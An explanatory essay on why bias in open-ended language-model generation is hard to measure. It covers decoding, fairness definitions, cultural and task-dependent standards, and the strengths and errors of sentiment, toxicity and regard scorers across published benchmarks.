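# Why bias in open-ended text generation is hard to measure, and why several metrics are needed

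## Open-ended text generation and how bias in it is measured

Bias in text generation is a systematic difference in how a language model writes about, or for, people of different social groups. A model might give the women in its stories worse jobs than the men, or describe one religion in harsher words than another. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) presented what they called the first systematic study of such differences in open-domain generation, which means producing free text on any subject, where many different outputs are acceptable. People disagree, across cultures and tasks, about which differences count as bias. Even if they agreed, bias would be hard to measure because free text has no answer key for counting a model's errors.

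### How a language model continues a prompt

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far. To continue a prompt, a separate rule called the decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one token. The software appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length.

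- Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and finally returns the most probable complete one.
- Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to one.
- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. The set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where few are.
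- Temperature is a setting that combines with sampling. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely and a value above 1 evens out the odds.

Greedy and beam search are deterministic, so the same prompt yields the same text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed why these methods work poorly for open-ended writing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full list of tokens produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have enough probability to make a text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to exclude those unlikely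 tokens.

Because the model samples its output, a single continuation of a prompt is only one of many texts the model could have produced, and an evaluator who reads just that one has a sample of one. The bias score also depends on the decoding settings, so changing them can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

Some language tasks leave a model little freedom in how it answers. In coreference resolution, for example, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours," "him" refers to the librarian, whatever anyone assumes about the sex of librarians. The WinoBias test set pairs sentences in which the pronoun fits an occupational stereotype with sentences in which it does not, and the bias score is accuracy on the stereotypical sentences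 minus accuracy on the others. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, ran it on five open-weight models and found gaps between 6.7 and 29.2 percentage points on cleanly written prompts. This score is easy to interpret because it is the accuracy a model loses when the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

The same approach works for translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences for checking whether a translated profession carries the gender indicated in the English original. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used it to test translation from English into Italian, which often requires choosing a masculine or feminine noun. TowerInstruct, a model tuned for translation, got the gender right for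 72.9% of the men and 52.0% of the women. Manna and colleagues then replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The Italian noun still needed a gender, but the English sentence no longer indicated one, so "there is no notion of correctness", as they put it. They instead reported that 75.2% of the nouns whose gender their software could detect were masculine. Unlike an error rate, which should ideally be zero, this share can't be judged until someone decides what it should be.

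Open-domain generation is in that second position all the time. Nobody can mark a continuation of "The woman worked as" wrong, and this undoes the best-known formal definitions of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds for programs that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the person's group. Equalized odds requires

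Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In lending, equalized odds requires both groups to have the same chance of approval among people who will repay, and also among people who will default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only among those who will repay. Both criteria depend on the true outcome, Y. A story about a woman at work has no true outcome, and it has no predicted outcome, Ŷ, because a paragraph is not a yes-or-no decision.

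In their survey of the field, *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) therefore judged these definitions not directly compatible with open-ended, randomly sampled text. They included demographic parity in this judgment, but it is easier to adapt. It requires only that Pr(Ŷ = 1) be equal across groups and does not involve Y, so an evaluator can apply it by defining a Ŷ, for instance by counting a text as positive when its sentiment score passes some threshold. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) based their metrics on this idea in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*.

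Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. Similarly, a model could produce equal shares of positive sentences about two groups while praising one for competence and the other for looks. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) add in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that people rarely, if ever, regard zero disparity as achieving fairness. They also doubt that supplying a true outcome would help much, because a general-purpose model serves so many populations and uses that there is no single target population on which to equalize anything. They are more hopeful about evaluations tied to one use.

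Another approach is to ask multiple-choice or yes/no questions, whose answers an evaluator can count. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that such tests cannot detect differences that appear only in free responses, which are what most people use these models for. They formally describe a full solution, which would need a function H that extracts from any response its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Where group membership is irrelevant to a request, H should have roughly the same distribution whichever group the prompt mentions. H has no general form for open-ended text, so Demir and colleagues substitute the output of a reward model, a program that grades response quality with a single number. Other researchers substitute sentiment or word counts. All of these are proxies,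 measurable properties that stand in for bias.

### The measurement pipeline

Studies that use proxies mostly follow one procedure. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) calls it the standard pipeline. The 2019 experiment by Sheng and colleagues is an early, clear example.

The evaluator first chooses which groups to compare and which words will represent them. Sheng and colleagues compared women with men, Black with white people, and gay with straight people. They acknowledged that two groups for each attribute do not represent real-world diversity.

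Sheng and colleagues wrote ten prompt templates with a blank for the group, five about occupation ("XYZ worked as", "XYZ earned money by") and five about respect ("XYZ was known for"). Filling the blank in the first template gives "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". These are counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the group they mention, so a systematic difference between the continuations should be due to that one word. Other prompt sets use the openings of Wikipedia articles. More recently, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) generates realistic open-ended questions automatically and has people verify them. This approach responds to a flaw in older prompts built around controversial statements. Current models often reject the premise of such a prompt or point out its bias, and existing evaluations wrongly count that reply as biased.

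The third step is sampling. In two published continuations, GPT-2 described the man as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and the woman as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Two outputs are very little evidence of bias, so Sheng and colleagues drew 500 continuations for each group in each context to measure it.

A scorer then assigns each text a value. The two scorers here were VADER, a rule-based sentiment analyser, and a classifier that Sheng and colleagues had trained to measure regard. Regard is how favourably a text presents the person it describes, as distinct from the text's overall tone. Sheng and colleagues had found that two popular sentiment analysers rated a sentence about someone working as a pimp for 15 years as neutral.

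Finally, the evaluator compares the groups, in this case by their shares of negative, neutral and positive texts. GPT-2 produced more negative associations for the woman on the occupation templates, but more for the man on the respect templates. The model and the groups were the same both times, and a study with only one set of templates would have missed one of these results.

The comparison also needs a baseline, which most studies have lacked. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The 14.9% is therefore not evidence of gender bias on its own, because swapping the gender also changes the wording,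 and models react to wording. Against the same kind of baseline, the researchers still found clear gender bias when models inferred occupations from biographies. Their tests used fixed answer options, but sensitivity to wording is unlikely to be a milder problem in free text, where a model's output can vary in far more ways.

### What a metric scores and how it compares

The last two steps of the pipeline can be treated separately, which makes the large literature easier to follow. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) draws on 146 papers and rewrites 22 published fairness metrics as combinations of a scoring function, which produces one or more numbers for some examples, and a comparison function, which turns the scores of different groups into a result. The paper deals mainly with classifiers. For generated text, the corresponding questions are whether the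 metric scores words or sentences (or short passages treated as sentences), and whether it then compares means, shares or whole distributions.

| Metric | Unit scored | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Regard ratio | Sentence | Shares of negative, neutral and positive texts |
| Score ratio of Akyürek and colleagues | Prompt plus continuation | One group's mean score divided by the other's |
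| Sentiment fairness metrics of Huang and colleagues | Sentence | Distance between whole distributions of scores |
| Gendered word co-occurrence score | Word | Average size of the log ratio between a word's probability given female terms and given male terms |

Whether a metric detects bias can depend solely on how it compares the groups' scores. Suppose a scorer rates texts from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Every text about group A scores 0.5, while half the texts about group B score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups have the same mean, so a ratio of means shows no bias. But comparing the share of negative texts, counting scores below 0.3 as negative, shows a difference: half of B's texts are negative and none of A's are.

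Huang and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores so that the result would not depend on a chosen cutoff. In their opening example, GPT-2 continued "My friend is a/an <occupation>, and we..." 1,000 times for a baker and 1,000 times for an accountant, and they scored each text with Google's sentiment tool. The baker's texts were more positive. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the average amount by which the scores would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. This distance alone does not show which occupation had the lower scores, whereas a table of each group's share of positive and negative texts would. Sheng and colleagues warn in their survey that reducing bias to a single value could also erase historical inequalities between groups.

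### The 2021 recommendation

Evaluators have many choices in designing an experiment, and those choices can distort its result, which Sheng and colleagues call experimental bias. Their 2021 survey recommends "using multiple metrics to cover many types of biases at various granularities" for three reasons. Most studies examine one demographic dimension, often gender and from a Western perspective, although reducing bias on that dimension might worsen it on another. Most studies also rely on a single proxy, although proxies work at different granularities. Each dataset tests for specific kinds of bias and reflects the backgrounds of the people who made it.

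Only the point about proxies is strictly an argument for more metrics. If the prompts mention only men and women, adding a second metric won't measure religious bias, and if they mention only Western occupations, the results from every metric will be limited to those occupations. Closing those gaps requires covering more groups and using more prompt sets.

The term "granularity" is also imprecise. The survey's examples are sentiment, which applies to sentences, and the ratio of gendered words, which applies to words. It does not list the distribution as a level, although its decoding experiments use the distributional metrics of Huang and colleagues. A distribution is a way of comparing scores, and those scores may come from the same sentiment tool whose scores another metric averages. If that tool scores "pimp" as neutral, both metrics will include that error.

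Sheng and colleagues argue that evaluating across dimensions and granularities can help reduce experimental bias, but they do not test this. Their argument depends on the metrics having different flaws, since metrics that share a flaw can give consistent but wrong results.

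## What counts as bias differs between cultures and tasks

To tell whether several metrics share a flaw, researchers need to know what the metrics should detect. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology in *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that many did not make this clear. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague reason for studying bias, or none. About 32% had no apparent ethical motivation and often focused on system performance instead. The papers also used "racial bias" for several different problems, and fixing one need not fix the others. In some papers it meant that a model's internal representations placed African American names close to unpleasant words. In others it meant that a sentiment tool scored sentences with those names differently, or that a toxicity detector rated tweets in African American English as more offensive.

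### Kinds of harm and who suffers them

Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by the type of harm they addressed. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Generated text can cause representational harm just by being read. It causes allocational harm when someone acts on it, and the survey by Sheng and colleagues gives the example of a mistranslation that leads to an arrest. The survey also adds vulnerability as an intermediate harm, because misinformation or leaked personal data can leave a group more exposed to the other two.

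Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Typically, a paper warned that stereotypes might distort the screening of job applications, then measured the stereotypes rather than the screening. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as serious in its own right, and stating who is harmed, how and why. The difference between the two harms limits what an evaluator can conclude from a score. If a model writes gloomier stories about one group than about another, that is evidence of how it portrays them, but it reveals very little about who would get a job if the model screened applications.

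The evaluator also has to decide whose treatment to examine. Sheng and colleagues distinguish bias towards the people a text describes, the people it addresses, and the people who produce text, including those who write to the system. Most metrics cover the people described, because the text then includes both a mention of the group and the words used about it. To study bias towards writers, researchers have compared how a model continues prompts in African American English and in White-aligned English.

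A text can be biased in how it treats the person it addresses without saying anything about a group. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for an email refusing an employee's request for leave. The drafts are apologetic when the employee is called Emma and curt when she is called Fatima, though the manager's request is otherwise the same. A metric that searched the drafts for statements about women or Muslims would not detect this bias.

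### Four standards for a story about a nurse

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model portrays people fairly when asked for a story about a nurse. The evaluator collects 1,000 such stories, all set in a country where nine in ten nurses are women. Evaluators use at least four standards for an unbiased result.

| Standard | What it requires of the nurse stories |
|---|---|
| Identical treatment | If the request specifies a male or a female nurse, the stories differ only in names and gendered words |
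| Match to real-world proportions | About 900 of the 1,000 nurses are women |
| Equal representation | About 500 of the 1,000 nurses are women |
| Recognition of relevant differences | The stories differ by gender where gender would matter to a nurse's life or work, and only there |

A model that writes 1,000 stories about nurses cannot both match the real proportion, with 900 women, and split the genders evenly, with 500. Matching the real proportion avoids exaggerating it, but also repeats the result of whatever kept men out of nursing. An even split works against the stereotype but gives readers a false picture of the profession. Requiring the model to treat men and women identically does not determine which proportion is right, because the original request mentions no gender. A model that made all 1,000 nurses women would meet that requirement if it wrote the same kind of story about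 a man when asked for one.

Treating groups identically also conflicts with recognising relevant differences between them. A realistic story about a male nurse might include a patient who asks for a female nurse to help her wash, a scene that would not arise if the nurse were a woman. A test with counterfactual prompts would record that scene as a disparity.

Evaluators often choose between these standards without saying so. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed identical treatment, so a model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score. They distinguish descriptive tests, which have a factual answer; normative tests, which depend on stated values; and correlation tests, which do not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.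 More than half of the benchmarks were correlation tests. "The woman worked as" and the nurse story are also of this type.

To test whether models recognise relevant differences, Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One legal question concerns a shop that forbids headwear and asks what it might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. They computed two scores:

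DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

Here A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguished between the groups, B the number on which it picked the wrong group, and C the number on which it wrongly treated the groups as the same. D and E are the numbers of questions on which it picked one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model correctly identified, and CtxtAware is the share of its distinctions that were right. Guessing gives a score of one third on both.

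In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither sex was. An instruction that seems to reduce bias, when bias is defined as treating groups differently, can therefore make a model less factually accurate.

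The questions are multiple choice, so they do not show how often this happens in free text. They also cannot establish which differences are relevant. One set is based on the assumption that underrepresented groups deserve extra recruitment efforts, which many people dispute. Wang and colleagues let users choose the sets whose values they accept, and advise against averaging scores across sets.

### Groups and stereotypes change with the place

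Which differences count as bias depends on the groups a society distinguishes. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They list caste, religion, class and ethnicity among the grounds for discrimination, along with signals of them, such as surnames and spending on beef or pork, which can reveal caste or religion. What a signal indicates can also vary within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village. A test that covers mainly US groups, such as the BOLD prompt set, will miss caste bias.

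India also has its own standard of fairness. Its constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for groups that have suffered centuries of subordination, and nearly all the interviewees raised them as a model for fair algorithms. An assistant that encouraged a Dalit applicant (from the most oppressed group in the caste order) but not a Brahmin applicant to seek a reserved place would be giving correct advice under this policy, though it would be biased under a standard that requires identical treatment.

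Researchers have since built tests for such settings. *IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Akshay Govind and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,575 sentences on caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status, which language experts and social scientists checked. One example sentence places a Brahmin family in a luxurious mansion, and another places a Dalit family there. To an Indian reader, the first fits a stereotype and the second contradicts one, but general-purpose software for comparing meanings treats them as nearly the same because they differ by one word. Santhosh and colleagues trained an encoder, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to separate the two types. They then asked seven open-weight models to fill in blanks such as "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion" and used the encoder to label the results.

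If p is the share of stereotypical sentences, their bias score is

100 × (|0.5 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)|).

A model would score 0 if it wrote stereotypical sentences half the time, and 50 if it wrote them three quarters of the time. Disability bias was high in most models, and religious bias was comparatively low. The exact scores are less reliable because the paper's text and results table disagree: Gemma-3 1B has a caste score of 17.1 in one and 5.3 in the other.

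An even split between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes is also a questionable ideal. One of the dataset's anti-stereotypes is that Hindus "never care about superstition", which is as sweeping as the stereotype it opposes. A model that alternated between the two would get the ideal score of 0. A sentence that made no generalisation would still have to be classed as a stereotype or an anti-stereotype.

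Pandey and Chhetri (2026) wrote more than 2,400 sentence pairs about gender, race, caste and religion in Nepal and tested seven models in two ways. First, the models rated their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100. Depending on the decoding settings, they preferred the stereotype in 36% to 43% of pairs. Second, the models continued the first six tokens of each stereotypical sentence, and software compared the continuation with the full stereotype and its opposite. By this measure, 74% to 75.5% of completions were stereotypical.

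That second result is doubtful. Under the stated rule, a completion counted as stereotypical only if its similarity to the stereotype exceeded 0.7. This type of similarity cannot be negative, so if 74% of completions had passed, the average would have been at least 0.52. The reported average is about 0.22, so the 74% figure cannot come from that rule. The agreement test has a different problem. A model might agree with one of its stereotypes, "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed to enter temples", either as a description of discrimination or as an endorsement of it, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

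### Words and grammar change with the language

The Nepali test used English prompts, which Pandey and Chhetri acknowledge may hide biases that would appear in Nepali. Evidence from other languages makes that likely. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model supplied the rest. The researchers recorded an association when a second attribute was at least twice as common with the fixed one as overall and the excess was statistically significant.

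About half of the harmful associations a model produced in a given language appeared in at most one other language, so testing only in English would have missed many of them. For instance, English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, describe how stereotypes can pass from one language to another inside a multilingual model. A bias test in any one language, such as Hindi, therefore needs to include stereotypes that speakers of that language might never have produced themselves.

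Differences in grammar make it hard to produce comparable bias tests by translation. In *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 304 stereotypes from 37 regions and had speakers translate them into 16 languages. They considered generating counterfactual versions automatically, but a swap that changes one word in English, from "Women are nice" to "Men are nice", also changes the adjective in French, from "gentilles" to "gentils". Some stereotypes need more than one change even in English. In "Working women can't be good mothers", the word "mothers" depends on "working women". When *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applied a strict group-then-attribute format to the dataset, only 194 of the 304 stereotypes were usable in English, and 158 in Chinese. A comparison of scores across the languages would therefore use partly different stereotypes.

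Even when a translated test works, it may measure something the original did not. In English, a prompt can ask for a description of "a person" without suggesting a gender. The German equivalents are "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch", which is masculine, although both can refer to anyone. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) used both words in prompts that contained no stereotype. In three of the eight models, the character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender about 80% of the time. An evaluator who used only "die Person" could mistake this effect of grammar for a preference for women. Some models also showed real preferences. Claude 3 Haiku made 93% of its classifiable characters female, while Mistral Nemo made 72% of its classifiable characters male.

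Evaluators can instead start from local text. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) draws 12,000 test items from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German, and translates only the search terms used to find them. This keeps the original wording and local references, but the items are no longer parallel, so a difference between the French and German results could come from the posts rather than the language. Evaluators usually have to give up some local authenticity to match tests more closely across languages, and vice versa.

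### Raters bring their own norms

The labels in SHADES suggest that people from different countries disagree about which texts are biased. Mitchell and colleagues asked the dataset's creators to mark where each statement was a recognised stereotype. "Good kids don't cry" received that label for France, India, Brazil and China, among others, but not for the United Kingdom or the United States. The labels came from only 43 people, so a missing label may reflect the experience of one or two of them. The labels also record whether a stereotype is familiar, not whether it does harm.

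Le Jeune and colleagues did ask about harm, but only in one country. They recruited 247 people in the UK, about 90% of them White, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. They avoided a global panel because they expected people with opposing cultural assumptions to give polarised ratings that would "dilute" the signal, but they did not test this. If they are right, a single-country panel gives more consistent ratings by excluding people who would disagree, and the result is a British judgement of stories written in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The researchers accept that their raters may have missed local harms and describe their counts as lower bounds.

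Raters can also differ within a country. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for toxicity. The researchers told some of them about possible dialect differences, and these annotators were significantly less likely than the others to call the same tweets with features of African American English offensive.

Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the problem. In StereoTales, the 23 models' average harm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the British panel's. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. Compared with a panel from another country, the models might appear to underrate the harm of different kinds of stereotypes.

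### The case for a shared core

There is still a good argument for a common definition of bias despite these differences. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared in SHADES. In StereoTales, some harmful associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between women and administrative support jobs. Some intuitions about fairness are also widespread. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study which found that children came to dislike receiving less than a peer in all seven societies studied, from Canada to Uganda. A shared definition would allow comparison between models and countries, and would prevent developers from excusing demeaning output as local custom.

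People can recognise the same stereotype but disagree about what is wrong with it. "Kids are pure at heart" was a recognised stereotype in more than 30 regions, but few people would make it central to a definition of bias. Favourable generalisations can still do harm, because praise can also reduce people to their group. The study of children found a common intuition about fairness, but it also found that dislike of receiving more than a peer was more prevalent in the West. Disagreement over quotas is partly about whether receiving more than others is unfair.

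A core set of tests limited to biases that every culture recognises would also leave out caste, and so miss some of the most serious discrimination in South Asia. The evidence fits the more modest position that a short list of common tests can serve as a minimum, covering, for example, demeaning language and the most widespread gender stereotypes. Local tests then have to cover the rest, and a model that scores well on the common tests may still do badly on the local ones.

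### Standards change with the task

Even within one culture, the same sentence can be acceptable in one task and biased in another. Suppose a novelist asks for a speech by a villain who despises immigrants. The speech should be hostile, so a low sentiment score would show that the model followed the request. Bias would be easier to find across many stories, for instance if the villains were immigrants far more often than the heroes were. Comparing those rates is a correlation test, so the evaluator would have to choose a baseline, such as real-world proportions or an even split.

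A news summary should be judged against its source article. If the article reports that a court convicted an immigrant of fraud, a faithful summary will contain a negative statement about an immigrant, and softening it would be an error. The model would be biased if it mentioned nationality where the article had not, or if it kept such details for some groups and dropped them for others. Equal sentiment across groups would be the wrong target for this task, because the events reported in the articles differ between groups.

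For a job reference, identical treatment is a much better starting point. Two employees with the same record should get equally strong letters, because a weaker letter could lose one of them the job, an allocational harm. This could happen even if both letters were equally positive in sentiment, since praise for warmth may help an application less than praise for brilliance. Relevant differences between employees can still matter. For example, if one employee completed fewer projects because of a year of parental leave, ignoring the leave would make the comparison less fair.

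## Scoring whole sentences: sentiment, toxicity and regard

An evaluator has to choose a scorer to find out whether a model writes weaker job references or gloomier stories for one group than for another. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) presents three kinds of score for whole texts: sentiment, toxicity and regard. The best-known tools for computing them are several years old but still in use, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses one for each kind of score. Many other recent studies ask a language model to judge the texts.

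### Sentiment from word scores

VADER, which C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014, is a word list with rules attached. People rated several thousand words and symbols from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). "Good" has a score of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The software looks up each word of a text and adjusts its score for context. For example, "very" strengthens the word after it, while "not" reverses a word's score and shrinks it by about a quarter. VADER then adds up the scores and converts the total, s, to a value between −1 and 1:

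score = s / √(s² + 15)

"The man was good at his job" scores 0.44. Adding "not" changes the total from 1.9 to −1.41 and the score to −0.34. A word missing from the list has no effect, so a sentence about working as a pimp can be scored as neutral.

### Toxicity from labelled comments

Developers of a toxicity classifier usually start with a model such as BERT, which converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects how the words relate to each other. They then train it on online comments that people have labelled with categories such as insult, threat and obscenity. The trained classifier gives a new text a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and the evaluator chooses a cutoff. The differential privacy study uses a classifier called Detoxify and counts a text as toxic if any of its scores exceeds 0.5.

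### Regard, and where it differs from sentiment

A sentiment score does not depend on whom the positive or negative words are about. Sheng and colleagues designed regard to take this into account, and gave example sentences in which sentiment and regard differ. The examples use "XYZ" as a placeholder for a member of any group.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |
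| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |

The first sentence is positive in tone because the friend is happy, but that doesn't improve XYZ's reputation. The second sentence is sad but describes XYZ favorably.

To build a regard classifier, Sheng and colleagues took 360 generated texts and replaced the words naming the group with XYZ, so that the group would not influence the annotators. Three people labelled each text for sentiment and regard. The researchers kept the 302 texts with a clear majority label, trained BERT on 212 of them and tested it on 30. Its accuracy was 78% for the respect templates and 79% for the occupation templates. These figures are rough, because a single text in a test set of 30 can change the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

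The human labels also show when sentiment is an acceptable substitute for regard. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation between people's sentiment and regard labels was 0.95 for the respect templates but only 0.70 for the occupation templates. Texts about respect tend to contain adjectives that reveal the overall tone, whereas a job can carry high or low status without any emotional wording. VADER's scores correlated less with regard (0.69 for respect and 0.54 for occupation) because VADER also makes mistakes about sentiment.

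The regard classifier labeled more of GPT-2's texts negative when they were about Black people than when they were about white people, and when they were about gay people than when they were about straight people. This held for both sets of templates. The gaps in negative regard were wider than the gaps in negative sentiment measured by VADER. Human labels showed a similar difference, so it was probably not just an error of the new classifier. Sheng and colleagues concluded that a study relying mainly on sentiment may underestimate bias.

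### BOLD: prompts from Wikipedia

People seldom write sentences that begin "XYZ had a part-time job as", so results from such templates may not carry over to ordinary text. *BOLD* (2021), by Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, takes its prompts from English Wikipedia instead. It contains 23,679 sentence openings, cut off after six to nine words, about 43 groups in five domains.

| Domain | Groups | Prompts | Example |
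|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 18 | 10,195 | A flight nurse is a registered |
| Gender | 2 | 3,204 | It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye |
| Race | 4 | 7,657 | Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able |
| Religious belief | 7 | 639 | As a religion, Islam emphasizes the |
| Political ideology | 12 | 1,984 | The core principle of council communism |

The gender prompts are all about actors, so that differences between men's and women's professions do not affect the comparison. Coverage is uneven, with only 12 prompts about Hinduism. The prompts are also not counterfactual. Sentences about two actors differ in much more than gender, so some of the difference between the continuations may come from other differences between the prompts.

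Dhamala and colleagues had BERT, GPT-2 and three versions of CTRL continue the prompts, and compared the results with the original Wikipedia sentences. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ". This keeps the names themselves from affecting the scores, but other clues remain. One of their published examples has no name but begins "She studied ballet and tap".

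They scored the texts for sentiment, toxicity and regard, and also used word-based measures of emotion and gender. A text counted as positive if its VADER sentiment score was 0.5 or higher and as negative if it was −0.5 or lower. By this rule, "The man was good at his job" is neutral.

### How often the scorers agreed with people

Dhamala and colleagues then had crowd workers label some of the texts. The rank correlation between the automatic and human labels was 0.52 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity.

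| Label | Share of texts with this human label that the scorer found | Share of texts with this automatic label that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 56% | 64% |
| Neutral sentiment | 89% | 87% |
| Negative sentiment | 53% | 46% |
| Toxic | 67% | 81% |
| Not toxic | 89% | 79% |

VADER classified 81% of the texts correctly. The published rates imply that people labelled about 75% of the texts neutral, so a scorer that called every text neutral would have done almost as well. Bias studies depend mostly on the negative texts, and VADER missed nearly half of those. People also disagreed with more than half of its negative labels.

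The toxicity classifier did better, but on a small sample. The percentages correspond to 39 of 58 toxic texts detected, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 78%. Both samples came from the gender domain, so the scorers' accuracy on texts about race or religion is unknown. Dhamala and colleagues did not check the regard classifier in this way.

### What missed texts do to a comparison

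Errors like these matter less if they are equally common for every group. Let t be the true share of toxic texts about a group, r the share of toxic texts that the classifier finds, and f the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. The measured share of toxic texts is then

m = r·t + f·(1 − t).

If r and f are the same for groups A and B, the measured gap between them is

m(A) − m(B) = (r − f) × (t(A) − t(B)).

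As long as r is larger than f, the errors shrink the gap but cannot reverse it. If 3% of the texts about A and 1.5% of those about B are toxic, a classifier that detects 67% of the toxic texts and raises no false alarms will flag about 2% and 1%. An evaluator would correctly conclude that toxic texts are twice as common for A, but the measured gap would be about 1 percentage point instead of 1.5. With few texts, a real gap might shrink until it is no longer statistically significant.

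When a classifier's detection rate differs between groups, the comparison between them can be wrong. Suppose 3% of the texts about each group are toxic, but the classifier detects 80% of the toxic texts about A and only 54% of those about B. It would report toxicity rates of 2.4% and 1.6%, which would look like bias against A even though the true rates are equal. This could happen if the abuse of A consists of swear words and the abuse of B consists of insinuations. The average detection rate of 67% would not reveal the problem. To rule it out, an evaluator has to compare the classifier's labels with human labels separately for each group.

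### Two proxies that point in different directions

BOLD's results suggest that which gender the models seem to treat worse can depend on the choice of proxy. Texts about men had negative sentiment more often than texts about women (6.9% against 4.7%), but GPT-2's texts about women had negative regard more often than its texts about men (33% against 28%).

The two figures are not directly comparable, however. The sentiment figure pools Wikipedia with all the models, while the regard figure is for GPT-2 alone. Dhamala and colleagues report regard for each source:

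| Source | Positive regard, men | Positive regard, women | Negative regard, men | Negative regard, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8% | 31.1% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| BERT | 23.7% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 | 21.8% | 18.6% | 27.9% | 33.0% |
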